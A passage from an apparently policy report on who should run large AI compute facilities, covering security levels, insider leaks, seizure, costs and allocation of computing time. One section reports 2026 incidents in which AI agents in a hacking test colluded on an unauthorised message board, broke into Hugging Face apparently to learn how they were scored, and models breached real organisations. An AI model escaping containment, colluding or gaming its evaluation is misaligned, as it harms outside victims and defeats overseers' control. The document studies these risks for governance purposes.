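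A facility could avoid this problem by keeping its training halls off the internet and serving users from a separate building that holds only finished, narrow models. But the more inference the law reserves for the facility, the more of it must be connected to the internet.

Disconnecting a facility from the internet does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It reached the plant's control systems, which had no internet connection, probably on portable drives.

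### What companies and governments achieve

No developer is known to have reached SL5. Companies do not publish their levels, but in an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. Her task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its draft identifies gaps that no developer can close alone. For example, the makers of current AI chips do not claim that their protected memory withstands physical attack.

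Some of the requirements, such as shielding against leaked radio signals, concern the building, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that owners cannot meet them at short notice. A government that took over an existing commercial data centre would therefore start with an SL2 or SL3 building, and might have to build a new one to reach a higher level.

Governments have more experience of guarding secrets, but their record is mixed. RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 intruders got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to collect public information. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one source who said that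 classified systems were unaffected. *House committee wants details on DHS network hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a similar intrusion into an unclassified Department of Homeland Security network. These cases are weak evidence about the government's best-protected networks, which are the right comparison for an exclusive facility.

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti wrote in Persuasion that Rudd had "confirmed" this, but the statement comes from Warner. None of the published accounts quotes Rudd directly, and the NSA declined to comment.

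One official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies were testing the government's own systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Mythos identified weaknesses within hours, which does not mean it exploited them that quickly. Shashank Joshi, who had repeated Warner's words in The Economist, later warned against reading them literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stresses that nobody claims an outside intrusion.

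The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a 2026 model quickly found flaws in some highly sensitive networks during a government-arranged test. This is still a concern for an exclusive facility, because state ownership had not removed the flaws, and a facility housing such a model would have to assume that the model could search for weaknesses from the inside.

### Two insiders

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he moved with a British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb. The Americans relied on British security, which had cleared him despite reports of his communist past. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union largely copied that design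 for its first test in 1949.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. The project stayed secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union, which soon built its own bomb.

Los Alamos also shows why compartments are hard to maintain. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep the scientists in separate groups. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on open discussion because he thought it would speed up the work. It probably did, but it also let Fuchs learn about problems outside his own assignment. Strict compartments would not have stopped him altogether, since he worked on the bomb's central calculations.

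The case of A. Q. Khan is a closer parallel to a multinational AI facility. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created Urenco under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium together. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself, but in 1974 the firm sent him to the enrichment site at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate German centrifuge designs. His clearance did not cover such secret material.

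A colleague reported suspicions about Khan, and the Dutch authorities began to watch him. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975, but nobody arrested him, and at the end of that year he left for Pakistan with designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that the agency could follow him.

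Both men had been given access to most of what they took, so better locks would have made little difference. Both cases also involved more than one government, and one government's mistake exposed its partners' secrets. In Khan's case, the weak point was a contractor's office, far removed from the oversight of the treaty meant to control the technology.

An AI laboratory is even more vulnerable to leaks from people who remember its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training methods and design know-how. Someone may be able to pass on a useful idea in a conversation, whereas a large weights file can stay on one guarded server. Experts consulted for the paper rated bribery, recruitment and similar methods as highly feasible for attackers of every level, and careless talk as a major risk. The paper's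 central principle is therefore to compartmentalize knowledge so that few people understand the whole.

A leak of this kind would be especially damaging under a concentration limit. If the facility's methods were three years ahead of everyone else's, one leak could shrink the cluster needed for a dangerous run from a size satellites can usually find to one they may miss, given the rate of progress assumed earlier.

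MAGIC's limits on later employment only partly address this risk. A court can stop a former scientist from joining a laboratory in a member state, but a Dutch court could not have stopped Khan from working in Pakistan.

### Wide membership and secrecy

A multinational facility needs many member states to make the ban on other large clusters effective, but every member that sends scientists adds people who might leak. If 20 states each send ten people, and each person has a 0.2% chance per year of passing on something important, the chance of at least one leak is 33% a year. With 30 people, it would be 6%. The 0.2% is a guess, and it is probably far too low for someone whose own government has asked for the material.

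This is why Hausenloy and colleagues would admit only a few states to the most advanced research. The Centre for Future Generations similarly suggests tiered membership for Europe's project, so that it can expand later while protecting sensitive technology.

Tiered access protects secrets, but states in the outer tier must take the inner tier's word for what the facility is building, which leaves in place the suspicion that a joint facility was supposed to end. Compartments cause a similar problem for the resident foreign inspectors, who can't detect a forbidden training run if each of them sees only part of it.

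The conflict is less severe if the facility has separate access rules for different kinds of information. Inspectors need to see the job schedule, the chip count and the rules that a training run must satisfy. Neither they nor the member states need a copy of the weights, and hardly anyone else does, because researchers can send questions to a model without being able to copy it. Training methods are harder to withhold from inspectors, since an inspector who understands a run well enough to judge it has probably learned something about how to repeat it. If the United States and China ran the facility together, each would have to assume that the other would learn most of the facility's methods. Secrecy would then protect mainly against third states and criminals.

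### The agents that got out in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which led to the training pauses of 2026, was also a failure of containment. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

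Three Anthropic models also broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July.

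Public ownership would not by itself have prevented any of this. The agents got out because their test environments had some route to the internet and because nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. A civil servant can misconfigure a test as easily as a company engineer, and a state laboratory would have at least as much reason to test hacking ability. A true air gap would probably have prevented the attacks on outside organisations, whoever owned the computers, but not the agents' messages to one another.

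A public operator might be more willing to accept an air gap, because it would lose no customers by working more slowly. It would also gain less from skimping on isolation, for the reasons Hart and colleagues give. Public operation might well be worse for disclosure. Hugging Face was free to announce the break-in, and OpenAI let an outside group examine its agents' behaviour. The operators of a classified facility might have kept the incident and the investigation secret, as the Hanford plant did with its release of radioactive iodine.

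Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a kind of insider. They expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against it too, but their first draft contains no measures designed for it. The danger from such a model depends more on what the facility is allowed to train than on who owns it. A facility restricted to narrow systems would largely avoid the danger, but one that trained general agents would need defences designed for them.

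### Attack, seizure and the choice of site

A missile strike could destroy the facility even if its data were encrypted. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid in 1981, and a data centre with large cooling plants is an equally visible target. The facility's members could keep encrypted copies of its models elsewhere, but replacing the chips might take years.

Seizure by the host state is harder to prevent than an air raid, because the host already controls the police, the roads and the electricity. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief who wants to remain unnoticed, but it warns that security is much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

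International ownership does not rule out seizure by the host country. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mainly French and British. Britain, France and Israel invaded, but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

If one member seized an AI cluster, the others would have far less time to react than if it had seized reactor fuel. Barnard and colleagues allowed two or three years for turning seized fuel into bombs, while a site the size of Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two days.

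Technical controls might slow the host down. Several governments could each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that the chips would run and the models would decrypt only if, say, three out of five agreed. But the host would physically hold the chips and have as long as it wanted to open them, and current chips are not built to withstand that. The governments would need hardware that better resists tampering before they could rely on divided keys.

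Hausenloy and colleagues favour a neutral site and give Singapore as an example, because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. A small host has less reason to seize an AI cluster for military use, but is less able to defend one against a large state. Power is another difficulty, since the computing hardware at Colossus 2 alone can draw roughly a sixth of Singapore's peak demand.

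The alternative is to divide the facility among a few rival states. Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread the international authority's nuclear plants among states so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. With three equal AI sites, a state that seized one would have a third of the hardware and need six days for the same run, while the others would still hold two thirds.

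Dividing the chips among three sites would reduce both efficiency and secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each weight enclave to one building and require staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Copying every model to all three sites would also give thieves three places to steal it from. A better arrangement would divide the chips but keep the working copy of each model at only one site, though the states would still have to trust whoever guarded the other two.

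### The same conditions in a licence

A licence could require almost everything in this section, including sealed training halls, limits on outgoing data, two-person rules, and external tests of whether agents can escape. The regulator could also match the security level to the danger, requiring SL3 for a company that runs medical models and SL5 for one that trains the largest permitted systems.

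Vetting staff is the hardest part for a private company. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff clearance. They describe this as the strongest version the private sector can manage, but doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think the top two levels might require government help. But governments could help without owning the facilities. They already vet the employees of private arms manufacturers, and they could do the same for licensees and warn them about foreign spies.

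The number of licensees matters more. Thieves look for the weakest site, so average security is a poor guide to the risk of theft. If nine sites each have a 1% yearly risk of a breach and a careless tenth has an 11% risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 19%. Bringing the tenth site up to the standard of the others would cut that chance to under 10%. A regulator therefore has good reason to spend most of its effort on the worst operator, and to close the site if it does not improve.

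A government could perhaps supervise ten licensees this closely, but not 200, because it would struggle to find enough vetted staff and experienced testers. Few companies could afford an SL5 building either. Strict security conditions would therefore push a licensed market towards a handful of sites. Those sites could still differ in design and software, which would reduce the risk that one flaw exposed them all. A single public facility lacks this protection unless its operator builds its halls differently from one another and pays for the duplication.

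## Cost, speed and the sharing of computing time

An exclusive facility would already be expensive, and building each hall to a different design would add to the price. No government is known to own an AI cluster as large as the biggest private ones, so the evidence on public building comes from smaller supercomputers, plans not yet carried out, and large physics projects.

### What private companies spend and build

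Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about $2 billion a day, though some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary servers.

According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI estimates the cost of a single 1.1-gigawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has confirmed the figure.

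Private sites can also open quickly. Amazon announced its Indiana project in April 2024, and by June 2025 the New Carlisle site had computing capacity equal to 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 had no capacity at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by mid-October. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years, not counting the months a company spends finding land and power beforehand.

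### A European plan for 200,000 superchips

*CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table* (2024), a report by the Centre for Future Generations, gives a detailed costing of a public facility on this scale. It calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on at most five sites. Each superchip contains two B200 AI chips, and a B200 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The facility would therefore have the computing power of about a million H100s, or two thirds of what Colossus 2 has now.

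| Item | Cost over three years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage added to the chip price |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | A lump sum |
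| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The energy figure looks too high, since the report's own assumptions about price and use give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. The staff figure is based on pay far above a civil servant's, because the facility would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

At the mid-2026 exchange rate, €31.5 billion is about $36 billion, which the four American companies would spend in 18 days. That is also close to the estimated cost of New Carlisle, which had the equivalent of 690,000 H100s in March 2026. The European plan would get more computing for similar money, but a costing on paper is weak evidence that governments build more cheaply. The costing dates from 2024 and includes no separate budget for the defences an exclusive facility would need against attacks that states make a top priority.

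The plan can be converted into a price for computing time. Its 400,000 B200 chips would be available for 26,280 hours in three years:

- 400,000 × 26,280 ≈ 10.5 billion chip-hours
- €31.5 billion ÷ 10.5 billion ≈ €3 per chip-hour, whether or not the chip is working
- €3 ÷ 0.8 = €3.75 per useful hour if the chips are busy 80% of the time
- €3 ÷ 0.6 = €5 per useful hour if they are busy 60% of the time

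Even at the same chip price, a public operator's computing would be much more expensive than a company's if its chips sat idle more often. The calculation somewhat overstates the price, because the buildings would last longer than the three years it assumes.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes funding its facility through contributions from the EU, member countries and companies, along with income from licensing technology and renting out computing time. Its 2024 report adds that renting would limit the losses if the research failed, since companies and universities could still use the chips. A facility with a legal monopoly on large clusters would easily find tenants, because they could not rent one elsewhere. The monopoly would also let it overcharge them, so an outside regulator would have to approve its prices.

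The cost would also recur. If the chips and their connections lasted four years, replacing them would cost about €4.5 billion a year, more than three times CERN's annual budget. A particle accelerator can do useful research for decades, but if a government paid for one generation of AI chips and then cut the budget, its cluster would soon be obsolete and private companies would be barred from building a better one.

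### Public machines in Britain, Europe and the United States

Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol, shows that a public project can be quick. The government chose the site in September 2023 and committed £225 million, and the full machine opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip has about the computing power of an H100, so Colossus 2 has about 270 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, and a site that needs a hundred times as much may have to wait for new power lines or power stations.

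The EU's existing programme is larger but dispersed. Its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which give small companies free support, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. The Centre for Future Generations considers the AI factories too small and scattered for frontier development.

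The planned gigafactories would be several times larger. The EU wants four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s if each chip matched a B200. That is barely more than Colossus 2 has today. Chips bought in 2028 should be faster, but private sites will have grown by then too. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts that year.

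Up to €10 billion of the advertised €30 billion would be public money. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* puts the maximum EU contribution at €500 million for each smaller project and €1 billion for each larger one. That comes to €5 billion in total, which member states would match. Open Future found that only about €1 billion of the EU money was firmly committed, because the rest depends on a long-term budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

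The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025, when Colossus 2 still had no computing capacity. It expected four or five candidates and received 77. The selection was planned for the end of 2025, but the tender opened only in July 2026. The deadline for the large sites then moved from 12 November to 3 December, and later to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the November delay very regrettable. She explained that member states had asked for time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

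A consortium building an EU AI gigafactory will have at most 18 months from signing its contract to begin operating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. That is comparable to private building times. Most of the delay so far has come from agreeing who will pay and who will host the sites. A single government would have fewer parties to consult, so a state-run facility should be faster to approve than a multinational one.

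The gigafactories would also be less public than their funding implies, because industry would lead the consortia, while EuroHPC and 18 member states would buy computing time from them in advance. This resembles a licensed market with a large public customer. Companies can decline to take part, and Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics in late 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The chips would still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. A multinational facility whose members make no advanced chips would need an outside government's permission to buy them.

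The US Department of Energy has likewise turned to companies. In October 2025 it announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, and Solstice would have 100,000. The department also announced two machines with the chip maker AMD at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Lux for 2026 and Discovery for 2028. A presidential order in November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which is meant to link the department's computers and scientific data for research with AI.

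For the Oak Ridge machines, companies supply the hardware and capital and share the computing time with the Department of Energy. This arrangement gets a public laboratory its chips sooner. But if no other large clusters were permitted, the companies that helped pay for the facility would have privileged access to it, and their competitors could not make up for this by building their own.

| Project | Owner or leader | Chips | Power | Cost | Time to operation |
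|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Private | Equal to 690,000 H100s (March 2026) | 1,037 MW (6 November 2026) | About $35 billion | 14 months from announcement to first capacity |
| Colossus 2 | Private | Equal to 1,475,000 H100s (23 November 2026) | 946 MW (6 November 2026), 1,246 MW (23 November 2026) | No confirmed figure | Under 8 months from no capacity to 280,000 H100s |
| Isambard-AI | Public | 5,448 GH200s | About 5 MW | £225 million | 22 months |
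| European blueprint | Public | 400,000 B200s | 470 MW | €31.5 billion over three years | Not approved |
| One large EU gigafactory | Industry, with public customers | At least 100,000 | About 120 MW | About €6 billion | At least three and a half years from announcement |
| Solstice | US government with companies | 100,000 Blackwells | About 120 MW | Not announced | No date at announcement |

The 120-megawatt figures are calculated from the European blueprint's ratio of power to chips. The gigafactory's cost is based on the assumption that private partners would put up two thirds of the money at every site.

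### The collider and the fusion reactor

CERN's governing council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in the mid-1990s with a budget of about 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and a planned start in 2005. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs, or 18%, more. The collider started in September 2008, and nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged it so badly that repairs took more than a year.

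ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is far over budget and behind schedule. Its seven members (the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed their agreement in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and under the 2024 schedule, research will start in 2034.

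The two projects divided the work differently. CERN already had a tunnel, an experienced staff and one management that bought most of the parts. ITER's members contribute mainly by manufacturing components at home, because each wants its own industry to learn the technology. Parts from several countries must fit together within millimetres, and when some sections of the main vessel did not, repairs delayed the project by years.

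An AI facility would avoid much of this risk by buying standard chips from suppliers that have already built many clusters. It could still repeat ITER's mistake if every member insisted on hosting some of the hardware. The EU expects its seven gigafactories to be spread across at least seven countries, and one consortium proposes splitting a single gigafactory among Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The Centre for Future Generations warns that spreading chips across all participating countries would make large training runs unacceptably inefficient. Members would do better to contribute cash and let one operator place the orders, even though dividing the hardware can protect them against a host country seizing it.

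### Review, quotas and auctions

A private cloud company can sell computing time to whoever pays, but a public operator needs another rule for allocating it, or at least a reason for using price. The choice matters more when no other large clusters are permitted, because an applicant the operator turns away cannot lawfully go to a rival.

Operators of public supercomputers usually allocate computing time through scientific review. The US Department of Energy gives out about 60% of the time on its largest open-science machines through its INCITE programme. Researchers apply once a year, panels of scientists judge the merit of each project, and the computing centres check that the software can use so large a machine. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) proposes something similar for public AI systems. Every researcher would get free basic access, and only projects that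 needed a lot of computing would have to apply.

Expert review works well for comparing proposals to answer scientific questions. It is less suited to choosing between a translation service and a weather model, and a yearly round is too slow for a hospital system that suddenly needs more chips. The mathematician Koukoulopoulos worries that private AI companies could reuse researchers' unpublished work, but an exclusive facility would carry a similar risk, because applicants would have to show their plans to reviewers who might be competitors.

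Quotas based on contribution are simpler, and states may insist on them before they pay. EuroHPC paid for about half of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, and allocates half the computing time. The countries in the LUMI consortium divide the rest according to what they contributed.

An auction gives each hour of computing time to the highest bidder, and the bids show the operator what additional capacity would be worth. If users bid real money, a rich company could outbid a public-health agency whose work had greater social value. The operator could avoid this by issuing an artificial currency, as Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has done since 2005 to distribute donated food. Each food bank receives "shares" according to the need in its area and bids them for the deliveries it wants. A computing facility could issue credits to its members in proportion to their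 contributions and reserve some for science that no member would pay for.

### Three members and 100,000 chips

Suppose a facility has 100,000 chips and three members, A, B and C, with fixed quotas. A currently needs less than its quota, and B needs more.

| Member | Quota | Need this month | Used under fixed quotas | Used if members pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
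| B | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Fixed quotas leave 20,000 chips idle, while pooling would let B use them all. At the European plan's cost of €3 per chip-hour, the idle chips waste about €43 million in a 30-day month.

Pooling needs a rule about what borrowers owe. If chips were free and the operator divided them in proportion to stated needs, B could claim to need 80,000. The three claims would then total 130,000, and B would receive about 61,500 chips, 11,500 more than it could use, while A and C would get less than they needed. To discourage this, the operator could charge B's account for everything it reserved and credit A with 600,000 chip-days to use later, in return for the 20,000 chips it lent for the month.

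A might want its full quota back while B was partway through a training run. The members would then need 50,000, 50,000 and 20,000 chips, which is 20,000 more in total than the facility has. The sensible default is for each member to return to its quota when an agreed loan period ends. B could save its progress and continue on 30,000 chips, but the rest of the run would take about two thirds longer. An auction of credits would let B keep the extra chips if avoiding a delay mattered more to B than to A.

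Measuring quotas in chip-days instead of chips would also help small members. C could use 20,000 chips for the whole month or, if the others agreed to wait, all 100,000 for six days. On H100s at 40% utilisation, either option would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the cap that MAGIC proposed for everyone else. Sharing computing time by quota therefore does not make a run safe, and the facility would also need its own compute cap.

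Security limits how much the operator can share chips between training and inference. An inference service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If demand in that hour is twice the average, half of the chips are idle on average, and an ordinary cloud company would use them for interruptible training jobs. Housing training and inference in separate halls would make inspection easier and theft harder, but it would rule out this sharing, and the operator would have to pay for the extra idle time.

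A licensed market avoids some of these difficulties because a customer who needs more chips this month can rent them from another licensee. But it leaves chips idle at companies that would rather hold spare capacity than rent it to a competitor. If strict licensing conditions left only two or three licensees, customers could face high prices with no public authority to hear their complaints.

### Competition and duplicated effort

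One of the main economic arguments for a single facility is that competing companies train similar models separately. If five licensees each spend 10^26 FLOP on a general-purpose starting model, one shared run could save up to four fifths of the computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends such sharing for the countries in its proposed partnership. They would pool initial training, data cleaning and expert labelling, then concentrate on promising research that did not require matching the largest developers' scale.

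Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what the United States could do by pooling nearly everything. They assumed a government project with yearly investment similar, as a share of the economy, to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo space programme. By the end of 2027 it might command the equivalent of 27 million H100s, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. If the chips used 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation would come to:

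- 27 million × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP per second
- 2.2 × 10^22 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP

That agrees with Berg and Ho's figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. They thought such a project would reach this scale about two years ahead of schedule. Pooling compute without adding money or power would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and put it about one year ahead.

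Private spending has since overtaken the budget in Berg and Ho's scenario. They took $244 billion a year as the equivalent of the Apollo program's peak spending, and the four American companies planned to spend about three times that in 2026, although not all of it on AI chips in the United States. A national project's extra gain would therefore now come mostly from pooling computing resources. Berg and Ho also warn that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

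For a tool-only regime, the estimate is as much a reason for concern as an argument for efficiency. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 200,000 times MAGIC's proposed cap. A government that gathered a country's chips into one facility to slow AI down would also have the hardware to train a much larger model than any company could.

A count of duplicated FLOP leaves out the advantages of competition. Mary Shirley and Patrick Walsh reviewed 52 studies of state-owned and private enterprises for the World Bank in *Public versus Private Ownership* (2000). Private or privatised firms performed significantly better in 32 studies and state-owned ones in 5, while 15 found no clear difference. Shirley and Walsh concluded that the evidence strongly favours private ownership in competitive markets but leaves more room for doubt about monopolies.

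An exclusive facility would be a monopoly whoever ran it, so having a company run it might gain little. The realistic alternative is several private licensees competing with one another, and the survey evidence favours private operators under competition. However, that evidence comes largely from ordinary businesses and measures things like profits and costs, so a firm that saves money by risking other people's safety may look efficient.

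Research benefits from competition mainly because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. Suppose five approaches to making AI systems reliable each have an independent 20% chance of success. If five laboratories each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single laboratory that tries only one.

A central facility could also try all five. The Centre for Future Generations wants its European laboratory to run three to ten research programmes, with the leadership dividing the computing power among them. It argues that private companies mostly copy one another, so five companies may in effect be trying only one approach. That is a fair objection to the arithmetic above. But the members of a single leadership can also all miss the same thing, and a scientist whose idea they reject would have no other large cluster to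 use.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation may slow safety research, and their fallback network of laboratories would restore some variety. The operator could go further by reserving perhaps a tenth of the computing time for projects chosen by outside panels, including ones that the facility's own scientists had turned down.

Koukoulopoulos gives a reason to want less competition in some fields. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann worked for two years to improve a record on the gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days. He thinks such races discourage young researchers and reward speed over understanding. He proposes a public system alongside the companies, which does not require public facilities to be the only ones with large clusters.

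### When delay is a cost

A tool-only regime is meant to delay general, autonomous systems. If the exclusive facility takes five years to reach a scale that private companies could have reached in one, its slowness serves that purpose, and economists should not count the forgone general models as a loss.

The delay does harm when it holds up permitted work. A queue for computing time slows work on a model that reads medical scans as much as it slows dangerous work. It also slows research into how existing large models fail, which regulators need to decide whether the limits are too strict or too loose. A legislature that wants slower progress towards general AI can lower the facility's compute cap and still expect the facility's staff to answer applications promptly.

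Poor service would also weaken the limits. Hospitals and companies that waited years for permitted computing would lobby for exemptions, and some owners would be tempted to build undeclared clusters. If a government closed the country's private clusters at once and its replacement took as long to open as the EU's gigafactories, nobody there could lawfully run a large cluster for three and a half years. The service for 100 million users described earlier would have to spread over many small sites or shut down. Taking over existing clusters would avoid most of that gap, although the government would have to pay their owners.

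A shared facility could also fall far behind those of rivals outside the agreement. If the computing capacity of the largest private site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 64-fold in three and a half years. A facility designed to match today's record but opened at the end of that period would have 1/64 of the capacity of the largest site abroad. Growth may well slow before then for lack of power or money. But a state that expected a gap even a tenth as large would be under strong pressure to abandon the limits, unless its main rivals had accepted them too.

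## Who controls the facility

Rival governments will be slow to accept limits on AI clusters unless they can also accept whoever is exempt from those limits. The same is true of voters at home, companies that lose their clusters and countries with no AI industry. State-run, multinational and licensed private facilities have different strengths on the three parts of legitimacy: consent, fair procedure and shared benefit.

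### Consent, procedure and benefit

If an elected legislature sets up a state-run facility, the country's voters have consented to it in the usual democratic sense and can change their minds at the next election. That consent may mean little if the project is secret. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Foreigners have no vote, and if the state is the United States, they make up 95.8% of the world's population.

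In a licensed market, voters consent to the licensing law but do not choose who runs the companies. A multinational facility has the consent of every government that ratifies its treaty. This consent is broader, but each voter has less influence over the facility, and some of the governments may not answer to voters.

A licensed market probably has the fairest procedure, at least in a country with independent courts. A company refused a licence can demand written reasons and appeal to a judge. A state that runs its own facility may also regulate it, and a hospital denied computing time there may have nobody to complain to. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a multinational facility's charter would have to create a tribunal for such disputes.

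Private licensees pay their profits to shareholders, though governments can tax those profits. A state that runs a facility could offer its own citizens cheap access and give foreigners nothing. A multinational facility could spread the benefits most widely, but only if its members agreed to pay for people who contributed little.

### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

The public debate in 2026 was mostly about who should own the leading AI companies, not who may run a large cluster. It is still relevant because the two sides disagree about whether companies or governments are the more dangerous owners.

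In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in the online magazine Zeteo, the American national security journalist Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs cannot be left holding a weapon of mass destruction on which people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend. He begins by writing that Anthropic thinks regulators should block a model's release above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for one kind of government action does not make smaller harms lawful. But a company that proposes the limit for its own product does have a conflict of interest.

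In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replies to readers who thought he wanted to rescue unprofitable companies. He says he wanted to expropriate the companies, and the article's subtitle suggests $20 and bus fare as compensation. He also objects that they are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would draw them further into it unless the law also kept the armed forces and intelligence agencies out of the facility.

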